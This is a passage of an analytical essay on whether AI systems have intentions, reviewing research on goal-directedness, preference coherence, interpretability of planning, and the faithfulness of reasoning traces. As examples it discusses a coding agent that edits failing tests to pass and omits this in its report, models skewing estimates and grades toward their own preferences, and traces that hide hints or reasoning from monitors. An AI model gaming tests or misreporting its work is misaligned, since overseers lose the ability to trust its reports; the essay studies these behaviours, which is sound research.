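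| Character | While the profile stays active; may recur elsewhere | High for a stable persona, low for a brief role | Only through the instance |
| Model with scaffold and memory | As long as stored plans still guide it | Depends on how well the parts work together | Can change files and check results |
| Group of agents | Can outlast its members | Depends on how it combines their views | Can divide up long tasks |
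| Human–AI team | As long as the people keep the goal | High for the goal, often low for the means | Widest, since it includes what people can do |

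## Do present systems pursue goals flexibly and consistently?

Each of these candidates can have an intention only if something keeps directing its behaviour towards an end. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* distinguishes two levels of goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung understands "aims for" much as Dennett would, so a system has a goal if ascribing it helps us predict, understand or control what the system does. A chess program meets this standard, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state.

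High-level goal-directedness is more demanding. The system must represent how valuable different outcomes are, separately represent which actions lead to them, and combine the two when it chooses. Dung contrasts this with habitual control, in which a system has learned only that certain actions tend to turn out well in certain situations. A coding agent might edit a failing test because it has worked out that the edit will make the test pass, or out of habit, because similar edits usually earned a good score in training.

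### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and return the rat to the lever. They deliver no food during the test, so the rat can't learn from new pellets that pressing is no longer worthwhile. If the rat presses less, it must be using what it already knows about what pressing produces. If it keeps pressing, psychologists call the behaviour habitual. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that rats tend to press less after moderate training and to keep pressing after extensive training.

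An animal might press less simply because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a way to rule this out. Each mouse was tested on two days. For 45 minutes before one test, it could drink the flavour it had earned by pressing, and before the other test, a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other.

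Experimenters can reduce the value of food to an animal by feeding it beforehand. With a language model, they can instead say that an outcome no longer matters. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes a test of this kind in people who had learned to respond to warning signals to avoid electric shocks to each wrist. The experimenters disconnected the equipment on one wrist and told the participants so. A purely goal-directed person would then ignore the warning for that wrist and keep responding to the warning for the other.

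To test whether an AI agent is goal-directed or habitual, a tester could have it run two scripts every morning, one to update a stock report for a warehouse in Leeds and the other for a warehouse in York. After fifty mornings, all still in the agent's context, a message in its inbox mentions that the York warehouse has closed for good. The tester withholds all feedback from both scripts. A goal-directed agent would drop the York script and keep running the Leeds one, while a habitual agent would run both. The message shouldn't tell the agent to stop, or the test would only measure obedience. In a control run, the message could report that an unrelated shop in York has closed.

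An agent could pass the test without planning in any full sense if it had stored a prediction of what usually follows each action and attached the new value to that prediction. *Predictive representations* points out that such a system could also explain the early animal results, because those experiments changed only the value of the reward. The tester could therefore add a second stage, in which the agent reads in a changelog that the two scripts have swapped functions. The agent should now run the script it had just dropped.

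Repeating a routine for fifty mornings within a model's context may also be a poor substitute for a habit that training has built into the weights. To test for a trained habit, the tester would have to devalue the outcome of a routine that is common in the training data, such as running a test suite after every edit.

### Coherent planning

The best-known measure of how long a task AI models can manage is the *time horizon*, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates them. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview,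 and warned that its current tasks cannot measure longer horizons reliably.

A model can't finish a task of that length without keeping many steps in order, so these figures are good evidence that models can plan competently. They don't show whose goal the planning serves. A builder who puts up a house competently may want the house, the fee or the client's approval, and we can't tell which until those goals would lead the builder to act differently. METR's tasks state the goal in the instructions and score whether the model reaches it, so a model with goals of its own could have the same time horizon as one that adopts whatever goal the prompt gives it.

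The figures also combine what a model is able to do with how fully it uses that ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{random}}}.$$

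Here $S_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average score, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random, and $S_{\text{full}}$ is the best average score that any policy with the model's capabilities could reach. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices yield an average of 15 cm, the model should average 18 cm given how accurately it can measure blocks, and it averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A model that measures badly can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

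In the experiment, eight models built towers from simulated blocks, which they could measure as often as they liked with a tool whose readings contained random errors. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block when that was its whole task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general tendency. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

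A low score may still reflect a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so even a perfect score would show only that a model works diligently on a task someone else set.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether a model fails in the same way each time. They divide its error into bias, how far its average result lies from the target, and variance, how much its results scatter around that average. The share of error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. For example, two coding agents might each pass 70% of a task's tests on average. One fails the same three tests out of ten in every run, so its error-incoherence is zero. The other fails each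 test at random 30% of the time. For each test, its squared bias is $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$ and its variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, so its error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repair and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because among answers to the same science question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex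 tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal.

The scatter is weaker evidence about goals than this conclusion suggests, because a system can fail in different ways while pursuing the same aim. A coding agent might edit the tests in one run and write code that returns the expected totals in another, failing different checks while seeking a passing result both times. Variance between runs does count against a single fixed goal in the weights, but each run is a separate instance that could still pursue its own end consistently from start to finish. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose targets they considered well specified, and they worry that bias would dominate if developers trained models on badly specified goals.

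### Flexible tool use

Ascribing a goal to a system explains most when the system loses its usual means and finds another. One of the block tasks tested a mild form of this by replacing 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high for goal-directedness. This supports at least Dung's minimal level, since the models kept working towards the arrangement they had chosen after disruptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more mixed result, in which an agent coped with altered environments but responded to irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

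In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send money to a recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all made more attempts for some recipients than for others. A mere habit of retrying failed commands would not depend on who was going to get the money, so the outcome seems to have affected how often the models retried, much as it affects behaviour in a devaluation test.

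Repeating a command that doesn't work shows persistence but not flexibility. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could choose the recipient, 68% of its runs continued until the experimenters' limit of 300 turns, by which point it had tried to send the money about 149 times. Everitt and colleagues warn that language models can get stuck in loops when a task calls for the same output repeatedly, so the number of attempts alone can't show whether the model was making a deliberate effort or acting out of habit. The models also had no other way to send the money, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have used one.

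Another experiment by Betley and colleagues did vary the available means. A group of friends asked the model to pick one of two activities in Los Angeles at random. In separate conversations, the model had rated how much it liked each activity. The table shows the correlation between these ratings and how often the model picked each activity.

| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
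| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

The clock gave the time in seconds, so the model still had to decide how to turn a number into a choice, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini kept favouring the activities they had rated highly. The coin left much less room for this, and the correlation fell to about zero. Models determined to send the friends to a particular activity could have ignored the coin or flipped it again, but they evidently didn't do this often enough to matter. The models' preferences seem to have influenced their choices where the method left room for it, without leading them to work around the method.

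### Stable preferences

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) ascribes agency to a system to the extent that it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of environments. He notes that language models work in many environments but may also adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. Researchers have therefore tested whether the models' preferences are consistent across questions.

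Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ that best fitted the choices:

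$$p = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the average utility of x minus that of y, $s$ is their combined spread, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability that the model picks x over y is $p = \Phi(d/s)$. If the average utilities are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by $s$, it picks the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

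In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with the 25% expected if it chose at random. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained similar when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long software logs. The result with the logs is some evidence against goal drift, in which a system's goals change over a long session. Reading a log is a weak test, though, because it gives a model less reason to abandon a goal than hours of work that the goal repeatedly hinders.

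A language model's preferences can contain few cycles and still not fit a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) objects that Mazeika and colleagues treat every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. It tests a stricter condition, that a model which usually picks x over y and y over z should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. It finds violations that wording and order don't explain, and in gpt-oss-20b's choices on moral dilemmas these violations fall into visible blocks of items. As the title suggests, a statistical model with several rankings fits such data better. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by testing whether one utility function fits judgements elicited in different ways.

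Context can also change what models choose. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt contained a cue associated with pleasure instead of practicality. Some of this is sensible, because buying a special treat is a reason to spend more. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account is hardly a reason to spend more, but it still raised the rate of premium choices by 36%. These results are evidence against fixed preferences, but people show similar effects, so the results don't show that models have no preferences.

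A model's ranking of outcomes may not affect anything else it does, which is a more serious problem for the claim that models have stable ends. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, that outcome was near the top of the model's ranking, and in the other it was near the bottom. Other models judged the pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

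| Comparison | How often the first won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because they did when prompted to. Perhaps they put the same effort into the job whatever the prize, as a professional translator might, so the result doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless. But it does show that we can't infer what will motivate a model from its stated preferences. The result for harmful outcomes complicates this, since some consequences did affect quality. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid those outcomes, and the comparison did not use the models' own rankings.

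*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in strategic games, where models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than their answers to preference questions implied.

Betley and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet with a friend, and would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause, although the user had asked for accuracy. Coding agents also gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from a more capable model. Claude Code favoured answers labelled as Claude's over ones labelled as GPT-4o's, but an instruction to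 grade fairly removed this bias. So these values influence behaviour even when nobody has presented the task as a choice between outcomes. Betley and colleagues don't assume that a model pursues them in every context, and the effect of the fairness instruction suggests that some of them can be overridden quite easily.

### From older models to current ones

In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence on whether language models act inconclusive, and models have since become much better at long tasks. The block-stacking scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems. Everitt and colleagues queried their models in March and April 2025, and one of the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR gave a 60-minute horizon. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. A newer agent might well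 measure each block as often as it needs to. The method would still be useful, since it compares a model's performance on the whole task with its performance on the separate steps.

The finding that models choose consistently between pairs of options has held up better. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more consistent, and Zhou and Ackerman obtained coherent rankings from 2026 models. But Zhou and Ackerman tested none of the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their finding that rankings don't act as incentives may not apply to those models.

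The results on incoherent errors are harder to extend to newer agents. Agents now work for much longer, which should make their failures more scattered if the observed trend holds. But newer agents may also correct more of their own mistakes, which Hägele and colleagues expect to reduce the scatter. With o4-mini, averaging several answers to each question cut the variance in proportion to the number averaged. An agent that acts in the world often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next.

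## Do language models contain states that work as intentions?

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal and works out steps towards it or relies on many routines absorbed in training. The difference lies inside the system, and researchers can inspect and alter a language model's internals far more freely than a person's. As a model processes text, its layers produce *activations*, long lists of numbers specific to that computation. If a model has an intention in the working sense, some pattern in its activations should settle what it does and guide its steps.

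### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a separate, usually small program that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations alone. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein explain the method with Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data did not include the rules or the board, but most of the moves it produced were legal. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

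This result doesn't show that the model uses a representation of the board. Its activations might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that list. To rule this out, researchers change the part of the activations that the probe reads, so that a white square counts as black, and check whether the model's next move suits the altered board. In Othello-GPT, it did. The same method works for grammar. If a prompt reads "I ate these" and researchers edit the representation of "these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become more likely than "apples".

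A probe can also pick up the wrong property. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe an attempt to detect from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. The researchers had trained their probe on affirmative sentences, and it failed on negated ones, so it had detected something narrower than truth. Later probes have done better. But even for Othello-GPT, the results differ greatly depending on whether researchers label each square by the colour of its piece or by whether the piece belongs to the player about to move.

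### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on mental representation from rival philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The state carries information about the world | Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations |
| It affects what the system does | Editing the represented board changes the next move |
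| It supports familiar patterns of reasoning | Othello-GPT did equally well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | GPT-3 saw numerical codes for shades of red and worked out the codes for blues |
| It arose through some process of selection | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors in prediction |

They acknowledge some contrary evidence. For example, other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT maps board positions to moves through thousands of one-off rules, which would make its behaviour look less like the pursuit of a goal.

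Meeting all of these conditions would not settle whether a state works as an intention. Othello-GPT learned to continue lists of moves, a task that requires representing which moves are legal but doesn't require preferring winning to losing. Its representation of the board describes the current position without specifying a goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein agree that beliefs, desires and intentions also require robust dispositions to act, but they leave open whether language models have them. In favour, they note that coding agents break an objective into parts, write out a plan, follow it and try again when a step fails. On the other hand, the user supplies the goal, a session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies rather than coherent desires. They consider instability the most serious objection, since a slight change in a prompt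 can make a model behave very differently.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the objection that a model behaves differently in different sessions. Each session might create a separate agent with its own desires, which fits the case for ascribing intentions to an instance. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that produces different behaviour in different sessions. The second reply needs independent evidence, because "pleasing the user" is loose enough to fit almost any record of behaviour. An internal state that tracked how pleased the user was likely to be would provide such evidence if editing it changed the model's choices. Goldstein and Levinstein think that access to a model's internals gives an advantage to those who, unlike Dennett, identify mental states with representations that have the right role.

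### Williams's five marks

To look for an intention inside a model, we need to know what role an intention should play. The philosopher Iwan Williams uses five marks of intention, several of them from Bratman. He doesn't present them as an agreed definition, and he expects some states to have only some of them. He makes his argument in a preprint, "Intention-like representations in language models?", and explains it in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*.

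One mark is *directive function*. An intention sets a standard for the world to meet, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, whereas a belief should match the world. Intentions can also have *temporally distant content*, as when someone intends to retire in their sixties. They can be *abstract*, as when someone intends to get a well-paid job but has no particular job in mind. The last two marks, *commitment* and *planning*, are familiar from Bratman. Commitment means that an intention settles on one option and resists reconsideration. Planning means that it prompts a search for means and rules out conflicting plans.

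Williams's first candidate is the *function vector*, which Todd and colleagues found by studying how models pick up a task from examples. If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will usually continue with "down". To find the vector for this task, researchers identify the components that contribute most to success, average each one's output over many examples, and add up the averages. If they then insert this vector while the model processes the word "common" with no examples, the model answers "rare". Other vectors make it translate English into Spanish or name a country's capital.

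A function vector therefore makes the model carry out a task, rather than only describing the prompt. It is also abstract, because the same vector works for many pairs of words. But specifying a task is a small part of what an intention does. A calculator's "divide" key also selects an operation that works on many numbers, and we wouldn't normally say that pressing it gives the calculator an intention to divide.

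### A rhyme chosen in advance

The second candidate comes from *circuit tracing*, which researchers at Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They built a replacement model in which simpler components imitate parts of the original. These components make it easier to identify *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, and to trace how one feature affects another. An *output feature* directly makes a certain output more likely. The method shows how the original works only to the extent that the replacement imitates it faithfully.

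The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". One can write such a line by improvising word by word and looking for a rhyme at the end, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it. Beckmann and Butlin noted that the model already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line. This representation was an output feature, which made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and also influenced the words leading up to it.

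They also reported an apparent link from end to means. A feature for producing a word that rhymes with "it" activated the features for several suitable words, including "rabbit" and "habit".

The table compares the two candidates, using what Williams says in the interview and what Friedman and Duede report of his paper.

| Mark | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Plausible: they trigger a task | Plausible: they promote a particular output |
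| Distant content | At least ten tokens ahead | At least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | Yes, since one vector covers a whole task | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Commitment | Weak, since they don't fully exclude one another | Weak, since rival words stay active |
| Planning | Less evidence, because the research wasn't about how the vectors interact | Fairly strong in the rhyme case |

In his abstract on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*, Williams calls the result "mixed" and says that the states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. He and five co-authors are more positive in a paper on AI artists listed on the same page, where they argue that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have considered necessary for making art may arise in at least some generative models.

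There is only modest evidence about how many tokens a model can hold an aim across. Ten may be enough for a line of verse, but the coding agent would have to keep its aim through thousands of tokens of file contents and test results. The rhyme case doesn't rule this out, although a longer task might work quite differently, with the model rereading its plan in its own notes.

### Directing or predicting

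Williams also finds complications with directive function. Pretraining involves only predicting existing text, so the "rabbit" feature might have survived because it helped to predict other people's rhymes. Some philosophers tie a thing's function to its history. On their view, for example, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped our ancestors. The feature might then direct the model's writing without having the *function* of doing so. Williams suggests whether a feature has this function could vary between models, because some kinds of training do involve generating text.

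A feature that is active while a model is still reading a prompt may also be descriptive, since the model isn't writing anything yet. If a user pastes in the whole couplet, the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line could represent how the model expects the poet to finish. Similarly, a model that continues a thriller may represent the murderer's plan, and this representation may affect every sentence the model writes, without the model itself planning a murder.

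Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective suggests a way to test whether a feature works as a prediction or an intention. As the model writes the second line, an experimenter could replace one of its words with another that leads away from "rabbit". If the feature is a prediction, it should fade, just as the detective would correct a wrong entry in his list. If it works as an intention, it should stay active, and the model's next words should lead back to "rabbit".

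### Is a Plan B compatible with commitment?

Williams considers commitment the weakest point because, at the end of the first line, the features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are all active and all influence what the model writes. The final choice also involves chance, since the system samples from a range of possible words. He imagines ten runs in which "rabbit" ends the line seven times and another rhyme ends it three times. He thinks this may be a deep difference from human intention, because models always activate many features at once, and biasing the output is often good enough for their tasks.

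Friedman and Duede object that people also keep alternatives in mind. We often carry out a plan in a way that lets us switch to another, so the alternative influences how we carry out the first. Their example is a model that has settled on "hat" as a rhyme but keeps the line compatible with "cat". They ask whether this is so different from human planning, but they don't claim to know that Claude works this way.

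They are right that commitment doesn't require us to forget the alternatives. Someone who intends to take the nine o'clock train may book a hotel near the coach station in case the trains stop running. Her backup plan affects her choice of hotel, but she is still committed to the train. She shows this commitment by taking the coach only if something goes wrong with the train. If she took the coach on three mornings out of ten while the trains were running normally, we would doubt that she had settled on the train.

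Williams's ten runs don't settle whether the model commits, though they seem to count against it for the same reason. Someone who tosses a coin each morning and sticks to the result is committed every day, but not always to the same thing. So we need to look within a single run. An experimenter could pause the model after the first word or two of the second line, while several endings still make sense, and let it finish the line many times from there.

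If "rabbit" is the plan and "habit" the fallback, nearly all the lines should end in "rabbit", and "habit" should take over when the experimenter suppresses the "rabbit" feature. If the two features are only competing biases, both endings should appear often even without intervention. This test, unlike the mere fact that both features are active, can support or refute Friedman and Duede's interpretation.

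A model may also be committed to something more abstract than a particular word. In Williams's illustration, the model ends the line with a rhyme every time, whichever word it uses. This resembles Bratman's player, who tries to hit both targets without intending to hit either in particular. The model might be settled on rhyming with "grab it" while several words remain candidates. An experimenter could test this by making a non-rhyming word fit the meaning slightly better and seeing whether the model still produces a rhyme.

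None of this tests whether the model resists reconsideration over time. To test that, the experimenter would have to offer the model a slightly better rhyme halfway through the line, just as the robot was offered a better errand.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede use the Plan B case to argue more generally that researchers can't identify a mental state by studying a representation in isolation, because different states can look the same until circumstances change. For example, someone planning a garden party may accept that it will rain, and hire a tent, without believing that it will. Either acceptance or belief could lead her to hire the tent, so finding that a representation guides behaviour doesn't show which of the two it is. Researchers have to vary the circumstances to tell them apart, because an acceptance should change with what is at stake, whereas a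 belief should change with the evidence.

They also cite a neuroscience case from Krakauer and colleagues. Weakly electric fish use electric fields to find objects in the dark. Scientists first applied signals that covered the whole fish and studied how it responded. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

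The fish example is a good argument for observing behaviour before deciding what to look for inside. In the rhyme experiment, the researchers first saw that the model could rhyme and then asked how. Friedman and Duede go further and propose that many important questions about language models can be answered by observing behaviour as prompts, tools, training and context vary, while largely setting aside whether the models have mental states. This approach may be enough for deciding when to trust a model, but it is less promising for deciding whether the model has intentions, because a model using only a large store of routines could respond well to every variation a tester thinks of.

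### Maps and shared representations

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines evidence from an agent's behaviour with evidence from its internal activations. A language-model agent moves through a grid with walls towards a goal square, and the researchers compare its moves with the best possible ones. They also train a probe on the model's activations to classify each square as empty, a wall, the agent or the goal. The probe was right about 70% of the time overall, compared with about 39% for a simpler, linear probe, and it located the agent and the goal roughly but consistently.

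Such a map can help to explain mistakes. Suppose the goal is on the right and the agent goes left. Its score falls whatever the reason for the move. If its internal map had the goal on the left, the agent was pursuing the goal sensibly but with a false picture of the grid. If the map was correct, the agent was pursuing the goal badly or pursuing something else. Similarly, the programmer wondered whether the coding agent had misunderstood her or had wanted a passing result by any route.

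This use of the map has limits, because the probe is often wrong and a more powerful probe may construct part of the map itself. Editing the represented position of the goal would be a stronger test. If the agent then headed for the new position and found its way around any walls in between, the representation would be guiding its route.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a set of representations, which they call the J-space, that many processes in a model can use. When they replaced "France" with "China" in this space, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. They also told a model to think about citrus fruits while it copied out an unrelated text. Concepts such as "orange" became active in the J-space, although the model didn't write them down. (Whether models can accurately report such states is a further question, but *Emergent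 Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* finds that they can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have injected.)

In the France and China result, a single change altered several answers in a coherent way, which is evidence that Block's lookup table could never provide. The citrus result suggests that a model can also keep something active while it does something else, as an agent with an intention often has to. But France and oranges are things to think about rather than goals, so we would still need to find a goal that works in the same way.

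### Looking for the coding agent's goal

Suppose researchers want to know whether the coding agent contains a state that works as an intention to pass tests. They could train a probe on past sessions, but they would first have to label each session with the agent's goal. In most sessions, passing the tests and correcting the software require the same steps, so the researchers couldn't tell from a probe's success which of the two aims it had learned to detect. They would need sessions in which the two aims lead to different behaviour, for example because a test is wrong or the quickest way to pass it leaves the fault in place.

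Once the researchers had a candidate for the intention, they could edit it in a new session with a read-only test file. Suppose that before the edit, the agent was looking for another way to make the test pass. If it then returned to the discount calculation, tried a second repair when the first failed, and reported any remaining fault in its closing message, editing one state would have changed several related actions, which a set of separate routines would explain poorly. If only its next command changed, the researchers would probably have found a habit.

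## Do the reasons a system writes down guide what it does?

A reasoning trace is much easier to read than a model's activations. Suppose that just before the coding agent changed the test file, it wrote in its trace that the shop no longer offered the discount, so the tests were wrong. If that is why it edited them, it was trying to correct the software but was mistaken about the discount. But it might have made the same edit whatever it had written, in which case the reason in the trace did not guide what it did.

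### Three requirements

For a trace to be practical reasoning, it has to help settle what the system does. That gives three requirements:

- The considerations in the trace affect the choice. If the agent would edit the tests just as often without the sentence about the discount, the sentence made no difference.
- Changing the considerations changes the action appropriately. If the agent had written that the discount still applied, it should have gone back to the function. If it had deleted the test file instead, the sentence would have had an effect, but not as a reason.
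- The agent carries out the conclusion. An agent that decides to leave the tests alone and then edits them has not acted on its reasoning.

*Position* (2026) describes a test for appropriate change. The tester changes the factors in the prompt that are described as decisive in the trace, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. For example, if a model recommends one of two flats and the reason given in its trace is that the flat is nearer the station, the tester could swap the two flats' distances and see whether the recommendation changes.

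Showing that a system carries out its conclusions is harder than it looks. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that replacing the trace of a system that navigates from images changed its decisions. The researchers recognised that the system might only be copying phrases such as "turn right", so in a further test they kept its own description of the scene and made the directions wrong. Its performance still suffered, though slightly less. A system that copies direction words would presumably also do worse in this test, so it would be more informative to change a reason without naming a direction, for example by adding that a wall blocks the left-hand path.

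Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a faithful trace can still be incorrect. The agent may have acted on its belief about the discount even though the belief was false.

### Adding a hint

The most common test of faithfulness uses multiple-choice questions. A model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If it switches to that option, researchers check whether its trace acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

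Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Across all hints except one that only reordered the options, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

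Young classified the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace described the answer as depending on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any trace with certain key phrases and passed the rest to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by key phrases and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
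| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then present some chemistry as its reason for agreeing. Such a trace contains the key phrase but doesn't give the hint as a reason. The stricter judgement, which counts only traces that give the hint as a reason, is the relevant one for practical reasoning.

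DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% earlier, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These figures therefore shouldn't be read as progress since 2025. Some traces may also have been right not to mention the hint. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and models sometimes change their answers for no relevant reason, so a model could have switched to the hinted option by chance. Chance switches would make up a larger share of the cases for hints that rarely worked, and the hint about an earlier conversation worked least often of the five.

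Models mentioned hints much less often in their final answers than in their traces. About 87.5% of traces mentioned them but only 28.6% of answers did, according to a rough keyword count, and for GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, although a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have no room to discuss hints. The omission in the coding agent's closing message is more serious, because the programmer would have expected the message to mention the edited test file. Researchers have also found that models can sometimes hide their reasoning from people who monitor it.

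### Is an incomplete trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A model's computation has many parts, so any summary in words leaves some out. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They then replaced these traces with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60% of the time. So some of the traces had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

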